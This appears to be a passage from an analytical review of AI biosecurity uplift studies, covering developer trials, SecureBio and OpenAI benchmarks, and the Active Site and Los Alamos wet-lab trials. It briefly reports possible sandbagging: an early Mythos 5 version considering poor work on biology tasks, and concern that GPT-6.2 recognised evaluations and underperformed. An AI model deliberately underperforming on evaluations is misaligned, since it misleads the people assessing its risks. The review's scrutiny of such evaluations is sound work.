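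The only comparison with work done without AI was the graders' estimate that the strategies would otherwise have taken between 40 and 95 working days to produce, with an average of 72.5. The teams took two working days (16 hours), which implies that they worked about 36 times as fast. The exact figure deserves little weight because the graders were guessing the length of work they did not observe, but an error large enough to remove the saving altogether seems unlikely. The exercise is better evidence that Mythos 5 speeds up trained biologists than that it replaces specialists.

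Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the public version of the system behind Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic (2026) also listed Claude Opus 5.5 among its models. The June trials tested the best Claude model of that month, and later models may do better.

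### Reflection's trial of Beam

Reflection, an American developer that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, reported a much smaller test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026. The company gave ten people access to its Beam model and ten access to Kimi K3, a rival with open weights. The participants had at most an undergraduate education, and none in science or engineering, so they were much closer to novices than Anthropic's biologists. They had five hours to write a virology protocol and could use only their assigned model. One expert scored the protocols against 14 weighted criteria.

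The Kimi K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4. Almost all of that difference came from one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups.

Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, that individual results could shift the averages substantially, and that results for one pathogen might not apply to others. It still described the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, and concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. One high score is too little evidence of a safety advantage. Showing that neither model gave material uplift would normally require a comparison group with only the internet, which the trial did not have. However, 17 of the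 20 participants scored zero, so people with this little training got little usable help in five hours. An easier task or better-trained participants might have shown more about the difference between the models.

Refusals may also have lowered Beam's scores. Reflection tested a version from shortly before launch, and its account of the trial does not mention removing refusals. In a separate test of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the versions in the trial refused at similar rates, some of the difference between the groups could reflect Beam's refusals more than its knowledge. That distinction matters for an open-weight model because people who download it can modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

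Reflection and Anthropic also chose different baselines. Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so small increases from one model to the next can add up. Reflection measured marginal risk against a current rival model. A developer using that method could report no added risk for every new model even as models in general became more dangerous. Neither baseline is wrong, but a reader who sees only the conclusion "no material uplift" cannot tell which one a company used.

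### Which companies publish trials

Most large developers had no comparable trial to show in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven companies in an index published that July. It credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial in biology, the planning trial for Opus 4. It listed "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, although OpenAI had reported its 100-person trial of GPT-4 in January 2024. GPT-4 was two years old by the time of the index, so that trial provided little evidence about OpenAI's newer models.

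Since then, at least two other developers, Amazon and Reflection, have published trials. Neither company was among the seven in the index, so their trials do not show whether the other six have become more open. The two trials also differ greatly in what they can establish. Amazon's had 527 participants and Reflection's had 20, but an index that records only whether a company has published a trial would score them the same.

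Anthropic's reporting has not improved steadily either. For Claude 3.7, it described the scores and their spread but not the group sizes. The April 2026 card gave the size of every group in the protocol trial and explained how conditions had differed between rounds. In June, the tests for Mythos 5 left out the protocol trial, which had let readers compare four models on one task. Anthropic gave a larger role to the scenario trial and the plant-science exercise, which it reported mainly in words, without team scores. As the models became more capable, the published evidence relied more on judgement and less on numbers that outsiders could check.

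Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of what participants got right and wrong could help an attacker. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results that it considers sensitive, and shares its complete assessment with outside partners who test the models. But for every trial, companies could safely publish the number of people in each group, the control group's average score and a confidence interval. These figures would resolve many of the doubts about the results so far.

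### A developer's interest in the result

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the outcome, because a bad result may delay the product or make it more expensive to release. The company also chooses the task, the participants, the level that counts as alarming and the details that it publishes. In the published trials, this problem shows most clearly in how companies interpret their data. Reflection treated a difference caused largely by one person as a point in Beam's favour. Anthropic had a good reason to change its standard, but no outside body had to approve the change.

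The bias can also make models look dangerous, because a company may gain from a reputation for powerful models or for unusual caution. Anthropic has published several results that made release harder to justify, including the Opus 4 score, which it treated as a warning even though the score was below the company's own threshold. It has also described the plant-science result more strongly than a trial of six teams with no control group can support. A developer's alarming claims therefore need as much care as its reassuring ones, and the scores and group sizes are more reliable than the company's summary of them.

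Outside graders remove part of the problem. Deloitte had less reason than Anthropic to want a particular score, although it was working for Anthropic. Registering a standard in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7, also helps. Even with both measures, a company can still change the task for the next model or leave a trial out of its next report.

Despite these weaknesses, developers can test a model without safeguards before its public release, which other researchers usually cannot do. Outside teams that test a released product also finish too late to affect the decision to release it. Developers' access still has limits. Anthropic ran its Mythos 5 uplift trials on an earlier version of the model. That version had been trained not to refuse, but Anthropic noticed that it still considered refusing or doing poor work on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believed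 this had not significantly affected its conclusions.

Developers can give outside researchers access to models without the usual safety classifiers, as they did for the large laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. An independent team with the same access could run the trial, set the standard beforehand and publish the result whatever it was. The developer would still have to provide the model early enough for the team to finish before release. That is feasible for a written exercise lasting a few days, but much harder for a laboratory trial that takes months.

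## Tests on exam questions and computer tasks

A set of exam questions can cover much more of biology than a single plan or protocol can. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. The team was led by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Participants with AI could consult several companies' models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all three from the first half of 2025.

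### A trial across eight benchmarks

The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the team randomly assigned each person to one of these two conditions. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

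Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.5 times as high. That is a large gain, but novices with AI were still wrong more than 80% of the time. The unadjusted scores varied widely between tests.

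| Test | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving practical laboratory problems) | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical laboratory knowledge) | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A computer-based design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| A long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

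AI helped on every one of the eight benchmarks except the long virology exercise. All participants in that exercise received the key research paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, much of the gain on other tests may have come from finding the right information. But the exercise is weak evidence, because only 15 people did it and the team accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants.

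Experts working without AI had taken four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts' average on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. On a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the experts might have won more of these comparisons with equal time.

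### Novices who scored below their models

On most benchmarks, the best model alone outscored novices who could consult models. On the molecular biology test, for example, Zhang and colleagues report that models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A novice who copied the right model's answer to each question could have scored nearly twice as high.

The participants' comments suggest why they did worse. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. An untrained person has little basis for choosing between two confident but conflicting answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. When AI users said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35%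 for people with only the internet.

The trial therefore probably understates how much these models could have helped a more skilled user. Part of the gap exists because participants could not know in advance which model would score best. But people could close much of the rest by practicing or by trusting the models more, even if the models did not improve. Scale AI concluded that risk depends on how well people work with a model as well as on the model's capability.

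This lesson about elicitation applies most clearly to written tests, where a participant can submit a model's answer unchanged. In practical work, someone has to carry out the advice and notice when it fails, and a novice who trusts a model completely would also follow its mistakes.

Novices with AI clearly beat the models on only one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the test had only 18 questions, so these scores amount to five correct answers for the novices and about four for the model. A few participants also found questions from this benchmark online, so the team stopped collecting data on it early. The novices' lead could therefore be due to one lucky or looked-up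 answer.

### How much the trial can establish

The ten non-scientists provided all the answers on six of the eight benchmarks. They answered hundreds of questions, which allows a precise estimate of how AI affected those ten people, but they cannot represent novices in general. Some participants had experience testing LLMs or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most people would.

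The coding tasks involved more people overall but only about 15 per task. The design task scores are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with AI and one of six without it. If one more person had succeeded without AI and one fewer with it, the gap would have shrunk from 61 percentage points to 33.

As in other uplift trials, participants knew whether they had AI. Most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little incentive to cheat. It also gave people without AI little incentive to persist with a difficult question.

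Other problems probably mattered less. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results. Some answers to LAB-Bench, another benchmark, were available online, and the team trusted participants not to look them up. Neither problem could easily explain gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. The evidence that AI helped is strong, but how much it would help other novices is much less certain.

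The study's claim about safeguards has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that current protections barely hinder misuse. They drew this figure mainly from written comments, and people may not mention every refusal. The percentages in this section also fit a total of 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the study, so the paper probably counts some people more than once. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory techniques, which a well-designed safeguard should allow.

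### Models tested without people

In 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions from their own specialities. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

The model has a real advantage over the experts, but the scoring exaggerates it, so this gap does not mean the model has three times their knowledge. Each question has several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true one. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right about 23% of the time. At 92% per statement, the score rises to about 61%.

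SecureBio also tests models as agents with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with biologists who had PhDs or equivalent experience. Each model attempted three computer-based tasks, ten times each. Two tasks relied on well-documented methods, and one of these involved writing code for a laboratory robot. The third had no published method and required more original thinking.

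The experts averaged 33% and 20% on the two documented tasks and 22% on the third. Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task, as did Claude Opus 4.6 on the other documented task. Models did worst on the task without a published method. Three of them refused every attempt at it, so their results don't show whether they could do it.

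The experts' low scores may reflect the conditions of the test as well as their knowledge of biology. They had up to five hours per task and used close to that on each attempt, 175 hours in total, so some may have run out of time. All three tasks also required programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that experts fell behind most consistently on coding and were most competitive on the task requiring originality, which it suggests may be the most relevant to biosecurity.

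Liu and colleagues also tested robot code in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code for a routine procedure using a commercial kit, and all three attempts succeeded. A human assistant gave the model photographs and information about the setup, and passed back error messages until the code ran. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it had not always checked its own work in the simulated tests. The exercise shows that an agent can direct some physical work if someone else provides a working laboratory.

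### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides the biology tests into three groups. Some help the company decide whether a model has reached its High threshold, others concern the more serious Critical threshold, and the rest are for information only. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, Sol, as High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results had fallen slightly on the High tests and risen slightly on the Critical ones. SecureBio also found small gains on some benchmarks and losses on others, with no distinct jump in ability.

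Mowshowitz worried that the model might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI did report more signs in Astra than in the previous version that the model recognised it was being evaluated. That makes the concern reasonable but does not show that the model held back on these tests. Small changes in both directions could also be ordinary variation.

Some of the newer tests measure abilities that matter for original research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But with only 21 results, random guessing would get at least 14 right about one time in ten, if each result settles one yes-or-no question. A second test measures whether the model can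 develop new methods for computational biology, and grades their accuracy and novelty separately.

A third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete without guidance. The project involves harmless organisms and would take several weeks in reality. OpenAI has not set a score that would indicate concerning uplift, so the result cannot show whether the model has become dangerous. The simulation also assumes a well-equipped laboratory.

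OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to explore whether a version without refusals could suggest new biological threats. They judged it weak at combining known ideas in original ways. This fits the agent tests, where models did best on documented methods. However, the judgment comes from two people, and OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous.

### Scores above the expert baseline

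A model that outscores experts may still be unable to replace them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from earlier in 2026, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. But SecureBio's own scientists found when working with the model that it still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

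Once a model has passed the expert baseline, it is also harder to tell how much a higher score adds to the risk. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, but nobody has measured what more a novice could do as a result. Repeating the novice trial with newer models would give more direct evidence, because it would show how much better novices perform when the models improve.

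High scores can still help developers decide what to protect. They show which models have the relevant knowledge. Testers can also compare companies by running the same benchmark on each company's models, and they can get results before a model's release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, before the public release on 17 November.

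When SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's model with its outer safety filters switched off, it refused only 2.1% of requests on one high-risk benchmark. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its ability scores, so those scores measure a model's knowledge, while the refusal rate helps show how much of that knowledge a user could reach.

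New benchmarks may also reveal weaknesses that older ones miss. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks that require models to interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argued that older tests often use clear images chosen for scientific papers, whereas real laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The new tasks should be a better guide to whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong, though they do not require anyone to repair it.

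### Missing obstacles and missing details

Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They argued that a low benchmark score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous. The tests barely measured hands-on skill and access to a suitable laboratory, two obstacles that Peppin and colleagues had also stressed. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than most because its questions draw on tacit knowledge that people can put into words. Like any multiple-choice test, however, it cannot measure manual skill or access to equipment.

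The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from similar models, which supports the warning that high scores may not predict practical success. But a test can show that one obstacle has weakened without covering all the others. Some people already have laboratory skills and equipment but lack specialist knowledge, and a model that supplies it could help them more than it helps a novice. Ho and Berg accept much of this argument. They note that many people already have access to laboratories, and that virologists do not treat hands-on skill as clearly more important than other obstacles. They conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could make weapons with AI, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards because nobody could rule it out.

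They also complained that companies revealed too little for outsiders to judge tests that were not public benchmarks. Four of the eight companies had apparently published nothing about biological evaluations. Even the more open companies left out details that would have been harmless to publish, such as the range of possible scores or how hard they had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

Independent testing has since answered part of this complaint. SecureBio runs the same benchmarks on several companies' models, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it published its methods and a review of its work against an outside transparency standard. It accepted OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from the model but kept control of the methods. Outsiders now have a better basis for judging benchmark scores than they did in 2025, but they still have to trust companies about many internal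 trials and expert exercises, which often come closest to measuring what a person could do with the model.

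## Trials in working laboratories

To learn whether people can carry out a procedure, not just describe it, researchers have to give them a laboratory and wait for results. Hong and colleagues describe earlier public studies of hands-on work as rare, and as either short or limited to ten or fewer participants. Their own trial, run in the summer of 2025, is the largest and longest so far. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published two months before their paper, had ten participants.

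### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a control group with only the internet. They worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

Most participants were undergraduates. About half studied biological subjects and about a third studied other sciences or engineering, but few had done much practical work. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, the average score was below 5 in the control group and 5.0 in the AI group. Participants were probably more able than the general public, because the 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a norm of 100.

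Participants attempted five tasks that required basic laboratory skills. Three "core" tasks together modelled a longer workflow, and the other two were a warm-up and an extension. Active Site told participants what each task should produce but not how to do it. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Everyone worked alone and could repeat a task as often as time allowed. The materials were low-risk, and safety officers supervised but did not teach.

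The control group could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and Active Site blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The AI group had all these resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Active Site added two new models when their developers released them in August, near the end of the trial. Active Site banned studying at home. Four people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

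To keep the assessors from learning who had AI, an independent statistician assigned the groups. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers not involved in the assessment collected them. Staff received the two groups' samples mixed together.

Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who had used AI. They also made some changes along the way. For example, after the sessions had ended, they lowered the standard for success on one core task because the supplies they had provided made the original standard hard to reach. They could not have known which group this would help, which removes the usual reason to suspect such a late change.

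### The main result

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

So few participants succeeded that if two more AI users had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.18 instead of 0.79, reversing the direction of the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that the superforecasters and experts surveyed had expected a much higher success rate. The low rate left the trial with too little statistical power to detect a moderate effect.

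In absolute terms, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so AI is unlikely to have enabled more than about one extra novice in 14 to complete the core tasks within eight weeks. The interval also excludes a fourfold improvement like the one Zhang and colleagues reported on written and computer tasks. The small number of successes in the laboratory is therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference between the two February 2026 papers' results.

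The table shows the results for everyone who entered the trial. Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions, and the table counts them as not having completed the tasks. The letters stand for the three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
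| Core task A | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Core task B | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Core task C | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Warm-up | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Extension | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The AI group did better on every task except B, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Task A came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which can also detect a negative effect, would have given a p-value of roughly 0.1.

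Part of the AI group's lead on task C came from its lead on task A, because participants had to complete A before they could try C. In the AI group, 53 people completed A, compared with 42 in the control group. Of those, about 26% with AI and 21% without it went on to complete C, a ratio of 1.2 instead of the 1.5 in the table. The 1.5 ratio is still a fair measure of AI's total effect on C, which includes helping people reach it. But the results on A and C are not independent evidence that AI helps.

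### Signs of a benefit

Hong and colleagues had also planned a supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. Of these, 51 of the 64 people with AI (79.7%) completed task A, compared with 40 of the 64 without it (62.5%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

This is the strongest sign of uplift in the trial, but there are two reasons for caution. Participants decided whether to keep attending after they learned which group they were in, so those who stayed may differ between the groups despite randomisation. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, which makes a large distortion less likely. The team also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. OpenAI did make such a correction in its 2024 trial. This result would not have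 been significant under a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

AI users also succeeded at task A about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The six-day figure counts anyone who had not succeeded by the end as having taken the whole period, so it reflects both faster work and a higher success rate. A typical successful AI user did not necessarily finish six days before a successful control. Speed did not clearly differ on the other core tasks.

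The analyses up to this point followed plans that the team had made before it learned who had used AI. Hong and colleagues then explored the data further, because a simple count of successes ignores people who got most of the way. They divided all the tasks except the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and the only exception was the final step of task B. (Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17, also with one exception.)

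The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Someone who starts a task well is counted again at each later step, so a few capable people can put their group ahead throughout. The count also depends on how researchers define the steps. In task C, ten people in each group reached the intermediate milestone that the team had registered, which put the control group very slightly ahead. The 22-step analysis used an easier standard at that stage, and the AI group led by that standard.

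A statistical model of how far each person progressed estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. These figures suggest a benefit but do not establish one for any particular task.

Finally, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single model that allowed for differences in the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the participants. It estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, if the model's assumptions hold. The model gave about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence, since the two intervals come from different calculations.)

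The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though the AI group had done slightly worse on that outcome. The estimate favored AI because the model also used results from the separate tasks, where successes were more common and AI users usually did better. Pooling the tasks is a sensible way to learn more from a small number of complete successes, but it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Hong and colleagues also chose to pool the data only after seeing how few people had finished. Other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

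### Two fair summaries

Hong and colleagues describe their result both as no significant difference and as a modest benefit. They found no good evidence that AI raised the share of people who completed the core tasks, which was the question they registered in advance. The modest benefit is the most likely size of the effect when all the evidence is taken together. The estimate of 1.42 is above 1, which suggests a benefit, but its interval includes 1, so the data do not rule out no effect.

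Neither description supports the claim that AI is useless to novices in a laboratory. The data also don't show that it makes them 42% more successful, because that figure comes from a later analysis and has a wide margin of error. Hong and colleagues also write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That depends on what counts as substantial, since a fourfold increase is very unlikely but both intervals include a doubling.

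A modest effect on each task could also compound over a whole project. If a project had three tasks and AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.9 times as high. There was no sign of this in the trial, since AI users did no better on the core tasks as a whole. But the average effect on single tasks does not reliably predict the effect on a long series of them.

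### How participants used AI

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 per cent of its members uploaded images for the models to interpret. The group ran fewer web searches than the control group and spent more time with AI than with any single website.

Even so, both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better by watching a demonstration than by reading instructions. The survey may overstate YouTube's advantage over AI, because it counted each AI model separately, which could have split the votes for AI. Participants with AI could also use YouTube, so the trial measured how much AI adds to a large library of free demonstrations. A model might make more difference to someone without such videos.

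Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so general discouragement does not explain the difference. Only the AI users had seen the models' advice, including its mistakes. The chat records give some support to the AI users' doubts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

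Participants' opinions are still a poor measure of uplift. The AI group lost confidence in the models even though it did better than the control group on four of the five tasks. People may remember an hour lost to a wrong answer more clearly than the many small questions a model answered correctly.

Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at task A, whether use was measured by the amount of text they exchanged with the models or by the number of images they uploaded. The estimate was imprecise, and was compatible with heavier users having anything from somewhat lower odds of success to more than double the odds. Too few people completed the later tasks for Hong and colleagues to examine the question there.

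In December 2025, UK AISI reported a different pattern in its unpublished studies. It wrote that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had an LLM, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates or numbers of participants, and did not say how a control group had performed. Heavier use may not explain the success, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench. People who are stuck may also ask more questions. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigned people to different amounts of AI use or training.

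Reasoning ability was more clearly linked to success. On task A, the odds of succeeding nearly doubled with each additional standard deviation (15 points) on the non-verbal reasoning test. Previous laboratory experience made no visible difference, perhaps because nobody had much. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped one kind of participant more than another, but with this sample they could have missed small or moderate differences.

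### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study to test whether this kind of uplift could be measured. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Everyone attempted a common research procedure that took about three days and made a harmless product. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and people who failed could start again once.

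| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Product confirmed by a final laboratory test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first row shows a threefold lead for the AI group, but a lead at least that large would occur about one time in four even if AI made no difference. The last row is the fairest measure of success, because Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined a successful outcome as a positive final test. The groups differed by one person on that measure. One person in each group finished every step but had a sample that failed the test.

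When participants got stuck, a specialist also gave them brief guidance before a second attempt and sometimes helped them write a better prompt. This let the researchers see more of the procedure, but the results therefore do not show what either group could have done alone. The guidance may also have reduced the difference between the groups by giving the control group some of the help that a model would have provided.

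Romero-Severson and colleagues reasonably described their results as consistent with uplift but too few to measure it. The pilot does not contradict the Active Site trial, because a result from ten people is compatible with almost any effect that the larger trial did not rule out. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

The observations were more informative than the scores. In early practice sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak. They found it distracting and usually went back to reading text, although the researchers had expected it to suit beginners. The model also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers sometimes slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident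 mistake like this, which would be one wrong answer on a written test, can waste hours in a laboratory.

### Lessons for later trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task in a laboratory trial must be safe even when a beginner makes a mistake, and should resemble what a plausible attacker would need to do. They also recommended measuring success with instruments where possible, instead of relying on an observer's opinion, and dividing the procedure into segments so that someone who fails one can still try the next. The Active Site trial only partly separated its tasks. People who failed task A could work on task B, but they never got to attempt task C.

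They also recommended a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Their own procedure had been too easy to show a large difference, though the help from staff makes it difficult to judge how easy it was. A very hard task can show a large effect, but Active Site's core tasks were too hard for its trial to measure a modest one. Recording progress at each step, as both teams did, reduces this problem.

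One of their suggestions could bias a trial. They proposed making an easy task harder by adding obstacles, such as missing supplies or mislabelled samples, that people without AI might find hard to diagnose. Real laboratory work includes such problems, but if researchers choose obstacles because a model is good at solving them, they will find more uplift than they would with an ordinary set of problems. To prevent this, an independent group could choose the obstacles before anyone tests the model on them.

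The two teams disagreed most about statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that people and circumstances vary too much for significance tests to make sense in uplift studies. They preferred detailed records of what participants did and where they went wrong. Such records can help explain a result, but they can't replace a comparison of adequate size. In the trial, 53 people completed task A with AI and 42 in the control group completed it without AI. An observer who saw only the first group could easily have credited the model with far more than it contributed.

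Their rule for choosing the size of a trial is also hard to defend. They suggested dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure, so a 1% chance of giving up would call for at least 100 people using AI. But that probability doesn't measure how often AI helps people succeed. Even if AI did lead to success in 1% of cases, a trial with 100 people using it would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

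The Los Alamos team did not expect developers to run a laboratory trial for every new model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also observed that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed running one or more large experiments to find out exactly where AI helps, then using the findings to build simulated tests that could be repeated on later models. These tests would be quicker, but researchers would need to check periodically that the tests still predicted what people did in a laboratory.

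### What both trials left out

Both teams gave participants a working laboratory and supplies, so nobody had to obtain materials, buy or install equipment, or find a place to work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show whether participants could set up a laboratory or finish a complete project on their own. They also kept the tasks separate, so participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next, and they simplified some tasks, particularly task B.

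Because of these omissions, success rates in the trials are probably higher than they would be in a real project, but uplift could be larger or smaller. A model might help people plan purchases and choose equipment, and a trial that starts in a finished laboratory would miss that part of its effect. But if the missing stages depend mainly on money, contacts or legal access, a model might help little with them, and a gain at the bench would matter less.

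Other restrictions made the work harder than it might be in practice. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Los Alamos kept its participants apart, although staff could assist them. A real group would not face these limits and could divide tasks by skill. Participants, who at Active Site were paid by the hour, may also have been less persistent than someone with a strong motive.

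The models were ordinary chat assistants from 2024 and 2025. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems, better interfaces and more experienced users could all change the result, and they advise against treating their estimate as a worst case. The estimate is best read as what beginners gained from general-purpose models in mid-2025.

### Later trials and trained scientists

No one appears to have published a later laboratory trial of comparable size. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the September 2026 review, still relied on the 153-person trial when it described the laboratory evidence as mixed. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, and that the method could be extended to people with more training, such as PhD students.

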